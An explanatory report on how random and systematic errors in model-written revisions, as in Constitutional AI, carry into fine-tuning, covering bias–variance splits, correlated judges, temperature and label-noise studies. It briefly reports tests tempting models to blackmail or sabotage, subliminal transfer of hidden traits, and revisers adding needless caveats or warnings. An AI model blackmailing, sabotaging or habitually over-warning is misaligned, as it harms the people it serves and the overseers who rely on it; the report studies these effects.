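# Random and systematic errors in model-written revisions used as fine-tuning data

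## How a model's own revisions become training data

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can criticise an answer it has just written and then revise it. Developers collect these revisions and train a model on them, hoping it will give the better answer at the first attempt. Nobody has to write the training answers by hand, but any mistakes in the revisions also go into the training data.

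Suppose a developer's model has rewritten 10,000 of its own answers. Reviewers read a few hundred of the rewrites and estimate that about 2,000 of the full set are worse than the originals. The developer then has to decide whether to train on the set. Discarding it would waste the other 8,000 or so rewrites, which are no worse than the originals, and picking out the bad ones by hand would require the labour that the method saves.

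The effect of the 2,000 bad revisions seems to depend largely on what they have in common. If each contains a different mistake, such as a misremembered date or a dropped step in a calculation, the mistakes may well cancel out in training. But if 1,500 of them add the same needless warning, the model will probably learn to add it. This intuition is plausible, but it combines several claims about how revisions are produced and how training on them affects the model.

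### The procedure in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label answers as harmful or harmless. Human guidance on harm came instead from 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution. The first of the two training stages is supervised and uses the revisions as training data. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is trained to favour those with higher scores.

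The supervised stage starts from a model that had been trained only to be helpful and tended to comply with whatever a user asked. In the paper's example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictitious app. The researchers' program then adds a fixed instruction to the conversation, telling the model to point out what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its last answer. The model responds with a critique saying that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be against the law. The program then adds an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revised answer advises against the idea and mentions possible legal trouble.

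The researchers then pair the user's original request with the final answer and drop the first answer, the critique and both instructions. The result looks like an ordinary exchange in which the assistant declined straight away.

This trimmed exchange has the same form as the original, so it can be revised again. Bai and colleagues ran four passes on every prompt, drawing one of the 16 principles at random each time. Many of the principles overlapped, while others aimed at particular kinds of harm. Using more principles did not improve the revisions' harmlessness scores. The researchers thought it made the revisions more varied, but they did not measure this.

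The researchers used 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model generated the rest. Four revisions per prompt gave about 731,000 revisions. The researchers trained on revisions from all four passes, and added answers to 135,296 ordinary requests so that the trained model would stay useful. In this report, the reviser is the model that writes the critiques and revisions, and the student is the model that learns from them. The student may be the reviser itself, but here it was closer to an earlier copy of the reviser, a pretrained model that had learned only to continue text. The revision pipeline is everything that turns prompts into revisions: the reviser, its instructions, the sampling settings, and the number of passes.

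Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and judged that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". They still found the revisions generally less harmful than the original answers. These judgments come from reading samples rather than counting errors, but the paper's appendix shows such errors in a worked example. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. By the second pass, the model's answer describes stealing as unethical and illegal, strongly advises against it and suggests food banks. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. This mistake does little damage, because the model only adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality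 may be too intense for young children, although no child appears in the conversation. The resulting revision no longer mentions that stealing is against the law.

A bad critique sometimes makes a revision worse and sometimes has no effect on it. Another experiment in the paper suggests that for large models, it often has no effect. The researchers had models rewrite answers without a critique, then compared these revisions with critiqued ones using a preference model, a separate network trained on human comparisons to score answers as people would. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made almost no difference for large models, which would be odd if their revisions depended heavily on what the critique contained.

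The same scoring shows why an average cannot distinguish systematic errors from random ones. With each revision, harmlessness scores rose and pure helpfulness scores fell, although Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at high values. Average helpfulness would fall if the model made a consistent error, for example by saying less each time, but it would also fall if the model made unrelated mistakes that each left one answer slightly less useful.

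The wording of the instructions can affect how closely a revision follows the critique. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a study that derives principles from people's stated reasons and values, uses the same procedure with a stricter template that requires the model to improve the answer using only the specific critique and to keep the result short and clear. If the critique is mistaken, this restriction makes the mistake more likely to enter the training data. The request for brevity applies to every answer, including those that needed their length.

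Leaving the critique out of the training data also has a drawback, because the student is trained on a request and an answer with no explanation of why the answer took the form it did. Nothing in the data distinguishes a warning that the reviser added in response to a false criticism from a normal part of the answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with written feedback, notes that early work dropped the critique, while some later methods keep it as context so that the model learns how a criticism leads to a correction. Those methods risk teaching the model to follow criticism even when the criticism is wrong.

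### What fine-tuning does with a revision

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for". The model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the remainder going to less likely words. To write text, the program picks a token, adds it to the phrase and repeats.

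Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of one third is picked in about a third of attempts. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities before sampling. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four candidate words, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. Bai and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 throughout, so each of their revisions was one of many that the same prompt could have produced, and some of its faults may have been due to chance.

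Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model, here called the student, learns to predict given answers to given prompts. In this case the answers are revisions. The student receives a prompt and its revision, and at each position it assigns a probability to the revision's next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program averages these losses over a batch, adjusts the student's parameters to lower the average, and moves on to the next batch. Usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, because the aim is to teach the model to answer rather than to imitate users.

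This calculation does not measure the quality of a revision. Training updates the student's parameters by the same rule whether a rewrite introduces a false date or removes one.

Suppose 100 revisions reach practically the same context, and 80 continue with the right word while 20 continue with one particular wrong word. A student model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives the right word 0.99 and the wrong word 0.01 has a higher loss, 0.93, because the 20 exceptions add so much to the average. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the student the proportions in the data, not just the majority word. How often the student then writes the wrong word depends on the sampling settings. It does so a fifth of the time at temperature 1, about 6 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5, and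 never under greedy decoding.

### Revisions in current training

Developers still train on such data. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training data for later versions, including answers in line with its values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dataset, for which Claude reread each exchange beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. In tests that tempted the trained model to blackmail or sabotage, its misconduct rate was about 1 per cent with the rewriting step and 19 per cent without it.

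Throwing revisions away would mean losing a gain of that size, so some pipelines try to remove the bad ones before training. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models that handle both images and text revise their own failed answers to tasks such as counting objects and reading clocks. The models could consult an expert's answer, and only revisions that passed an automatic check went into the training set. When the researchers withheld the target answer from the revision instruction, models with 32 and 72 billion parameters still repaired more than 94 per cent of failures, while a model with 3 billion repaired fewer than 3 per cent.

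A check of that kind needs a right answer to compare with, which exists for the time on a clock but not for how many caveats a piece of medical advice should carry. When there is no answer key, the filter is often another model's judgment. For instance, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has a model answer questions with a constitution in view, keeps the answers whose content and reasoning agree with it, and then trains on them with the constitution removed. A filter like this catches violations of the written rules, but it may miss a habit that the rules do not mention or that the judging model shares.

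### The claim, step by step

The intuition about the 10,000 rewrites can now be put more exactly. It sets errors with no common direction (random errors) against errors that keep pointing the same way (systematic errors), and it runs as follows:

1. Fine-tuning fits the typical revision. The student moves towards what the revisions of similar prompts have in common.
2. Random errors are not typical. Any one of them is rare, and they pull the student in different directions, so they tend to cancel.
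3. Systematic errors are typical, at least for some kind of prompt. The student learns them as it learns everything else the revisions share.
4. Some systematic errors then grow. The student shows them more often, or more strongly, than the revisions did.

The first step is well supported if "fits" means that the student learns the proportions of different answers, but much less well supported if it means that the student settles on the most common one. This ambiguity also affects the second step, because a student that has learned the proportions accurately has learned the errors too, and whether they appear in its output depends partly on the sampling temperature.

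The fourth step is the one the loss explains least, because a student that only matched its data would show a bias exactly as often as the data did. Something else has to make the bias more frequent. One candidate is repetition, in which the student becomes the next reviser. Tayal and colleagues warn that systematic biases may grow when one model both writes and judges the training answers, though they present this as a risk and not as a measured result. *Reflect* (2026), which uses critique and revision to bring answers into line with stated principles, suggests how this might happen. Models fine-tuned on the method's output were sometimes worse at revising than an ordinary model. The paper's tentative explanation is that they had learned the surface features of a principled answer, including citing the principles by name, and that their self-check, which should have corrected this habit,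 then accepted such answers without revision.

The developer with 10,000 rewrites cannot tell from the one-in-five figure whether the errors are random or systematic. Reviewers who only mark each rewrite as better or worse would count 2,000 worse ones whether these all shared one fault or each had a different one. To tell these cases apart, reviewers would have to record what went wrong in each rewrite, and in which direction.

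## What makes an error random or systematic

To record the direction of an error, reviewers need a measurable feature of the revision, such as the number of caveats, whether a date is right, or whether the answer agrees with the user. They also need a trusted answer whose value for that feature they accept as correct. The signed error is the revision's value minus the trusted value. If a revision contains six caveats and the trusted answer contains one, the error is +5.

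JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, divides measurement error into two components. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably across replicates, which are repeated measurements of the same thing. Random error varies unpredictably from one replicate to the next, and people generally assume that it averages zero. Revisions are replicates when the same reviser rewrites the same answer to the same prompt, with the same instructions and sampling settings. The four passes in Constitutional AI were not replicates, because each pass rewrote the result of the one before.

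### The parts of an error

For a single draw on a prompt x, the error splits into three parts:

e = b + u(x) + noise

Here b is the average error over all prompts and draws. The term u(x) is the average error on prompt x minus b, so it is the same in every draw on that prompt and averages zero over all prompts. The noise is the remainder, which changes with each draw and averages zero on each prompt.

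Suppose half of a developer's prompts are medical questions and half are cooking questions. On average, the reviser adds three needless caveats to each medical answer and one to each cooking answer. Then b is +2, while u(x) is +1 for medical prompts and −1 for cooking prompts. If one revised medical answer has five needless caveats, its error is 2 + 1 + 2, and the last 2 is noise. Both b and u(x) depend on the mix of prompts as well as on the reviser. If the developer dropped the cooking questions, b would rise to 3 and u(x) would fall to zero, even though the reviser hadn't changed.

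The mean of e² splits in the same way, into b² plus the variance of u(x) plus the variance of the noise. If the noise in the caveat example has a variance of 2, the total is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used a related split to study how AI models fail. They kept each model fixed, usually sampled at least 30 answers per question, and separated the error of the model's average answer (bias) from the scatter around that average (variance). Their bias on a question therefore corresponds to b and u(x) together. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which would be 2/7 (29 per cent) in the caveat example. They also sampled 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and found that averaging the answer probabilities over E samples divided the variance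 by about E and left the bias unchanged. By the same logic, averaging over many draws from a reviser would remove the noise but neither b nor u(x).

Revisions by current models seem to share a direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and three commercial models revised the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback. It represented each text as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in varied directions, while all three models moved them further and in much the same direction.

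If the students' revisions serve as the trusted answers, this common shift is a large b. But all the essays were about self-driving cars, so the models might shift any text this way or only essays on that topic. In the second case, the shift would belong to u(x) in a more varied set of prompts.

### Recurrence and pattern

People often merge two questions about an error. One is whether it recurs when the reviser rewrites the same answer again. The other is whether errors on different prompts follow a pattern, so that the errors on some prompts help to predict the errors on others. Either can be true without the other, which gives four combinations:

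| | Pattern across prompts | No pattern across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs on the same prompt | The reviser adds a line about seeing a doctor to every medical answer. | The reviser always changes the founding of one town from 1284 to 1248, but gets other dates right. |
| Usually does not recur on the same prompt | Whatever the prompt, the reviser has a one-in-five chance of adding a needless apology. | The reviser drops a digit in one calculation and gets it right in the next draw. |

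The apology adds a systematic error, even though it would probably disappear if someone sampled the revision again. No revision can offset it by containing fewer than zero apologies. If the trusted number is zero, the average error is 0.2 on every prompt, so b is 0.2. The noise is the variation around that average, which is +0.8 when the apology appears and −0.2 when it does not. About 2,000 revisions in a set of 10,000 would contain an apology.

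The wrong founding date is a large u(x) on a single prompt. It is systematic by JCGM's definition because it stays constant across replicates. But in a training set with one revision per prompt, it looks like a random error because nothing else in the data resembles it. If fifty of the prompts asked about that town, the error would become a pattern.

For fine-tuning, it is useful to call an error systematic if it has the same direction on all prompts or on a recognisable kind of prompt, and random if it has no preferred direction and the prompt does not predict it. An isolated misconception falls between the two because it recurs but gives the student model little to generalise from.

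Other fields define "random" and "systematic" differently. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, calls errors systematic when they share a cause across instances, such as a term missing from the system's dictionary. It classes novel misspellings as random, even though a program with fixed rules would misread the same misspelling every time. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) calls errors systematic when they come from ambiguity in the task, and random when they come from the annotator. By that definition, a badly tuned model's errors are random even if it always makes the same mistake. A reported share of "random" errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

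Evidence that errors recur is easier to find than evidence that they form patterns. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions. When a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same thing. The test is strict, because a wrong answer that appears in 14 of the 15 samples counts as inconsistent. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors also tended to be specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

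On the questions that required the most reasoning, however, Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose as models grew, although this trend was noisy. Errors also varied more when models reasoned for longer. A large reviser might therefore repeat its mistakes about simple facts but make different mistakes each time it reworks a long argument.

A recurring error can have more than one explanation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on 28 per cent of the GPQA questions tested, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who ran the experiment, with repeated samples agreeing on a wrong answer. But when the researchers shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, the models' choices partly depended on the order. If a model picks a wrong option C every time, repeating the same prompt will not show whether it misunderstands that question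 or favours that position in general, but changing the order of the options will.

### What "unbiased" means for text

We can average the number of caveats across revisions, but not the revisions themselves. Averages can mislead even for numbers stated in the text. Suppose an event happened in 1912, and half of a reviser's sampled revisions date it to 1910 and half to 1914. The mean date is correct, though every revision is wrong. Hägele and colleagues measured only how much open-ended answers to safety questions varied, because bias is hard to define for such answers.

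In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, Domingos defines bias and variance without relying on a mean. Both definitions use the "main prediction", the answer that differs least, on average, from all the answers produced. This is the mean if differences are squared, and the most common answer if answers simply count as the same or different. Bias is the error of the main prediction, and variance is the average difference between individual answers and the main prediction. Domingos applied these definitions to models trained on different samples of data, but they also work for repeated draws from one reviser. With same-or-different scoring, a reviser is unbiased on a prompt if its most common answer is right.

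An unbiased reviser can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose 40 of 100 draws give the right year and the other 60 are spread evenly over five wrong years, 12 each. The right year is the most common answer, so the reviser is unbiased on that prompt, with an error rate of 60 per cent. Another reviser gives the right year 45 times and the same wrong year 55 times. It is biased, although it makes fewer errors. Taking the most common answer would remove all of the first reviser's errors, but would make the second reviser wrong every time.

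Variance adds errors when the most common answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, some of the departures from it are improvements. Domingos therefore adds variance to the error rate on unbiased cases and subtracts some or all of it on biased ones. In the example with 45 right answers, the reviser gets those 45 only because its answers vary.

This definition can miss errors that matter for training. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, bases its definition of *systematic examination error* on *what is common to several samples*. The definition covers laboratory results that are categories rather than numbers. In its example, the right answer is B. One set of examinations gives B 8 times, C 9 times, D 8 times and E 4 times. Another gives B 16 times, C 9 times and E 4 times. The systematic error is that C and E appear in both sets, even though B is by far the most common answer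 in the second.

The IUPAC definition fits fine-tuning better in this respect. In the earlier example, where 80 revisions have the right word and 20 have the same wrong one, the reviser is unbiased in Domingos's sense, but the student still learns to give the wrong word some probability.

### Correlated errors and biased errors

Averaging several measurements helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Take K errors, each with variance s², and suppose every pair has the same correlation r. Their sum has K variance terms of s² and K(K − 1) covariance terms of rs². Dividing the total by K² gives the variance of the average:

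s²[r + (1 − r)/K]

With no correlation, this is s²/K, which shrinks towards zero as K grows. With any positive correlation, it never falls below rs². The effective number is how many independent errors would have an average with the same variance:

K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

However large K becomes, this cannot exceed 1/r.

When one reviser produces several draws per prompt, their errors are correlated because all draws on a prompt share u(x). The correlation equals the variance of u(x) divided by the sum of the variances of u(x) and the noise. In the caveat example that is 1/(1 + 2), or one third, so ten draws on a prompt are equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones.

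Measured correlations can be much higher. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge whether an answer to a reasoning problem agreed with a reference answer, repeating each judgment ten times. On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even for the least correlated model under the standard instructions, doubling the judgments to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89, according to the formula. These were yes-or-no judgments, and revisions of free text may vary more. The same formula applies to groups of different models, as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

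Both formulas describe variation around the mean, so a constant bias does not affect them. Suppose ten revisers each add two needless caveats on average, and each varies independently around that average with a variance of 1. Their errors are then uncorrelated, so r is zero and the effective number is ten. Averaging the ten reduces the variance to 0.1, but the mean error is still two needless caveats because all ten revisers share the same bias.

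Under the standard instructions, the smallest model that Zhang and Martinez tested accepted 78.6 per cent of wrong answers, which is a bias towards accepting. It also tended to give the same verdict each time it judged the same item, with a correlation of 0.885. A model that accepted each wrong answer with an independent 78.6 per cent chance every time would have the same bias but a correlation of zero. Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation separately for right and wrong answers so that the gap between the two acceptance rates would not inflate it.

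Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, makes the same distinction in a mathematical model of panels of judges. Averaging leaves any bias common to all judges unchanged, and the variance formula applies only to the biases that vary between judges. If those varying biases correlate at 0.9, a panel of twelve reduces them about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. The panel's noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's, so its scores are much steadier than one judge's but almost as biased.

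### Hard cases

Biases on different kinds of prompts can also cancel in the total. Suppose a reviser adds two needless caveats to every medical answer and removes two necessary ones from every legal answer. With equal numbers of medical and legal answers, b is zero and the total number of caveats is correct, but a student that can tell medical questions from legal ones can learn both errors. The draws on each prompt are highly correlated here although the overall bias is zero, the reverse of the ten revisers above. To find such errors, reviewers have to average u(x) within each kind of prompt, and they may not think of every kind that matters.

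Whether an error appears random or systematic also depends on which feature reviewers measure. A reviser might habitually make false corrections, replacing right dates with wrong ones, but choose a different wrong year each time. If reviewers measure the year, errors of +1, −3 and +2 average zero, which is correct but doesn't reveal the habit. If they score each false correction as 1 and everything else as 0, the habit shows up as a positive b because no negative scores can cancel the 1s.

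*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports a similar pattern, in which confident errors on a mathematics competition often had no single stable wrong number. What a student can learn from false corrections also depends on the format of the training data. Constitutional AI did not train the student on the first answer, so a false correction would reach it only as a wrong statement. Data that included the first answer would also show the student a right answer being overturned.

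Whether an error has a pattern can depend on the observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same data can be random for one observer and structured for another with more computing power or knowledge. Its example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. Anyone with the program and the seed can predict every digit. Without the seed, no efficient method can predict them noticeably better than guessing, provided that secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe.

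Whether an error in the revisions is random or systematic could depend on the student model. If a reviser adds a warning whenever a question mentions a prescription drug, a student that recognises drug names can predict the warnings, so the error is systematic for that student. A weaker student may be unable to predict them, in which case the error is random for that student.

Human reviewers can miss patterns too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Cloud and colleagues that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait, such as a liking for owls, by training on number sequences from the teacher that seem unrelated to the trait. In that work, the student and teacher had to share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect does not require the same starting weights, training data, size or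 architecture. A student may therefore still learn a pattern from errors in which reviewers found none.

People may disagree about the trusted answer. JCGM allows the reference for a systematic error to be a true value, a very precise measurement or a conventional value. Much of what reviewers measure in revisions has only a conventional value. If a doctor thinks an answer needs no caveats, a lawyer thinks it needs two, and the reviser writes one on average, the average error is +1 by the doctor's standard and −1 by the lawyer's. The random error is the same by both standards, because it depends only on how much repeated revisions of the same answer differ from one another.

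Answer keys can be wrong too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that a minority of GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, including one that the model consistently answered differently from the official key. When a model supplies the labels, an apparent error may only be a disagreement with that model. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), one model wrote and screened the test labels, so "accuracy" measured agreement with that model. A labeller from a different model family agreed with 96.5 per cent of the 1,065 labels. This makes errors peculiar to one model less likely, but it would not expose a mistake that both models make.

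A model used as the standard can have a bias that favours rewritten text. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in passages on 80 topics, altering how certain, frequent or precise a claim was. Four judge models saw the identical altered sentence either in the original passage or in a passage whose other sentences had also been rewritten. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the rewritten passages. A short checklist of the claims to preserve cut these false approvals by 24 to 76 points, although only three of the eight comparisons met all the criteria Kaliutau set in advance. If such a judge were the standard, a reviser that kept turning "may" into "will" could seem unbiased while the student learned to overstate from its revisions.

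## Why random errors can cancel during fine-tuning

The second step of the claim is that random errors tend to cancel. Minimising the training loss is not enough to cancel them, because the loss is lowest when the student makes the errors as often as they appear in the training data. The errors disappear from the student's answers only if the decoding method favours the most probable answer and that answer is right.

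### What a perfect fit reproduces

Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the share of its possible revisions that give the answer y. Let q(y) be the probability that the student gives to y. The student's average loss on that prompt is

−Σ p(y) log q(y)

This sum equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which measures how far the student's probabilities depart from the shares in the revisions. The entropy depends only on the revisions, so training can reduce only the divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's probabilities match the shares exactly, as in the earlier example with 80 right words and 20 wrong ones. This is true whether the wrong revisions all agree or all differ.

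Real student models do not fit their training data perfectly, and this may lead them to favour correct solutions slightly. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on problems solved once correctly and once with a random error. The largest model assigned the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability, compared with 50 per cent for exact copying, but the smaller models did not favour it.

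### Decoding as a vote

In its standard form, temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability before rescaling, so an answer that was six times as likely as another becomes 36 times as likely. As T approaches zero, the most probable answer takes all the probability, which is greedy decoding.

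Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, and 40 per cent of the revisions give the right one. In one revision set, the wrong 60 per cent are spread evenly over the other nine answers, about 6.7 per cent each. In another set, they all give the same wrong answer. A student that fits its set perfectly would then be right this often:

| Temperature | Errors spread over nine answers | Errors all on one answer |
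|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 16% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the revisions, so it removes scattered errors but strengthens an error that most of the revisions share. The right answer can win without a majority, as in the earlier example with five wrong years. If 40 per cent of the revisions are right, greedy decoding gives the right answer unless a single wrong answer appears in more than 40 per cent of the revisions, which would be more than two thirds of all the errors.

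This condition does not exactly match the distinction between random and systematic errors. The reviser described earlier has a one-in-five chance of adding a needless apology, whatever the prompt. That error is systematic, but greedy decoding would probably remove it, because four revisions in five have no apology. Random errors have an advantage because they usually spread over many answers, but they cannot do so on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer.

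Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved more general versions of these results. In their setting, several experts answer questions, each answer earns a reward, and a model fits the pooled answers perfectly from unlimited data. The model achieves "transcendence" if its average reward is higher than the best expert's. In a revision pipeline, the revisers would be the experts. Three of the paper's propositions bear on the argument:

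- **Proposition 1:** Without a change of temperature, the model never beats the best expert. Each expert is equally likely to answer any question, so the model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities. Its reward is therefore the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.
- **Proposition 2:** The model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it does so under greedy decoding. As the temperature approaches zero, the model's average reward approaches its greedy reward. If the greedy reward is above the best expert's, the rewards at temperatures close enough to zero must be above it too. The converse holds because the range of low temperatures includes zero, which is greedy decoding.
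- **Proposition 3:** A model can beat a single expert who sometimes answers at random. Suppose the expert picks uniformly from n answers with probability ρ, and otherwise gives the right one. The right answer then has probability 1 − ρ + ρ/n, and each wrong answer has only ρ/n. Greedy decoding is therefore always right if ρ is below 1, and Proposition 2 extends the advantage to low temperatures.

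The ten-answer example with scattered errors is a case of Proposition 3, with ρ equal to two thirds. Of the three propositions, this one is also the closest to a model revising its own answers, because it has only one expert. But it assumes that the expert's mistakes favour no particular wrong answer, and a developer would need to check that.

The paper's formula for temperature uses exp(p/T) instead of the standard p^(1/T), so temperature 1 changes the probabilities. With ten answers and scattered errors, the student would be right 13 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 18 per cent at 0.5 under the paper's formula, compared with 40 and 80 per cent under the standard one. The proofs work with either formula because both lead to greedy decoding at temperature zero. In the paper's experiments, temperature 1 leaves the original distribution unchanged, as in the standard formula.

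Language models choose one token at a time, and the most probable first token may not begin the most probable answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example with two-letter texts. The text "ab" has a probability of 0.40, while "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.90, but rescaling them would not change their order.) Greedy decoding starts with "b" because the two texts that begin with "b" have a combined probability of 0.50, so it misses "ab", the most probable text.

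Scattered errors in revisions may likewise fail to cancel if they begin in the same way. Suppose 40 per cent of the revisions open with the right answer, and the other 60 per cent open with "However" and then make many different mistakes. With greedy decoding, the model would start with "However" and go on to one of the mistakes, even though the right answer is more common than any single mistake.

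### One revision per prompt

The proofs assume that the student learns how often each answer occurs for each prompt. But a revision set usually has only one revision per prompt, or a few successive versions of it. If the student treated every prompt separately, it would minimise its loss by memorising each revision, including the wrong ones, and there would be no majority of correct answers to cancel the errors.

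Random errors can therefore cancel only across similar prompts. This is possible because the student uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one revision also changes its answers to other prompts. In a simple model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, training changes each answer's score in proportion to p(y) − q(y), where p(y) is the share of revisions with that answer and q(y) is the student's current probability for it.

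Suppose a student starts by giving each of the ten answers a probability of 0.1. If the errors are scattered, the average push is +0.3 on the right answer and about −0.03 on each wrong one. If every error gives the same wrong answer, the push on that answer is +0.5, which is stronger than the push on the right one. In both cases the pushes stop when the student's probabilities, q, equal those in the data, p. The scattered errors have then cancelled in the sense that no single wrong answer is more probable than the right one, but the wrong answers together still have 60 per cent of the probability.

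Image classifiers provide direct evidence for this kind of cancelling. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images of handwritten digits, which have ten possible labels. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 with random labels. For any given digit, the right label therefore appeared about 11 per cent of the time, and each of the nine wrong labels just under 10 per cent. The best network still classified 91 per cent of new digits correctly. In another test, accuracy was almost the same whether the random labels were put on repeated images or new ones, so the network must have pooled information across similar images.

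The researchers also made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one, as expected from the voting argument. They attribute this to updates from random labels roughly cancelling within a batch, which leaves a small push towards the right label.

With too little data, random errors can hide a weak correct signal. The network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy when there were 10 random labels for every correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Adding random labels also left the number of correct ones unchanged, whereas in a fixed set of 10,000 revisions every bad one takes the place of a good one.

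A vote among a few revisions can be unreliable. In the ten-answer example, if the student can pool only three revisions with scattered errors, and ties are broken at random, the most common answer is right 48 per cent of the time. With five revisions, this rises to 63 per cent. A rare kind of prompt may have no more than five revisions in the whole set.

A model cannot infer some facts from similar examples. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example, because one person's birthday does not help to predict another's. They argue that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the pretraining data, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contain no errors.

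A revision that gives the wrong founding date for a town presents the same problem, because revisions about other towns do not correct it. The student may still give the right date, if it learned that date in pretraining and one wrong revision is not enough to change its answer, but that would be the result of pretraining and not of errors cancelling.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to add four-digit numbers. They replaced 5 per cent of the training answers with random wrong ones. By step 4,000, the model gave the right answer to almost all of those problems, although it had never seen their right answers. After step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end of training, it repeated nearly all of them but still answered new problems correctly.

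Errors can therefore cancel on new prompts and still appear on the training prompts. Stopping training early would have prevented this in the addition experiment, but it may not always work. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained simple two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the right ones.

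They also found that memorised errors can hide a rule that a network has learned. With 80 per cent of the labels wrong, the unmodified network answered new problems poorly, but its accuracy became nearly perfect when the researchers kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights. Greedy decoding could not have recovered the correct answers, because the memorised errors had changed which answer was most probable. But these networks went through their data 200,000 times, while fine-tuning often takes only a few passes.

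### Chess players and simulated experts

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where players make many different mistakes. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move from written records of online games, without giving them the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

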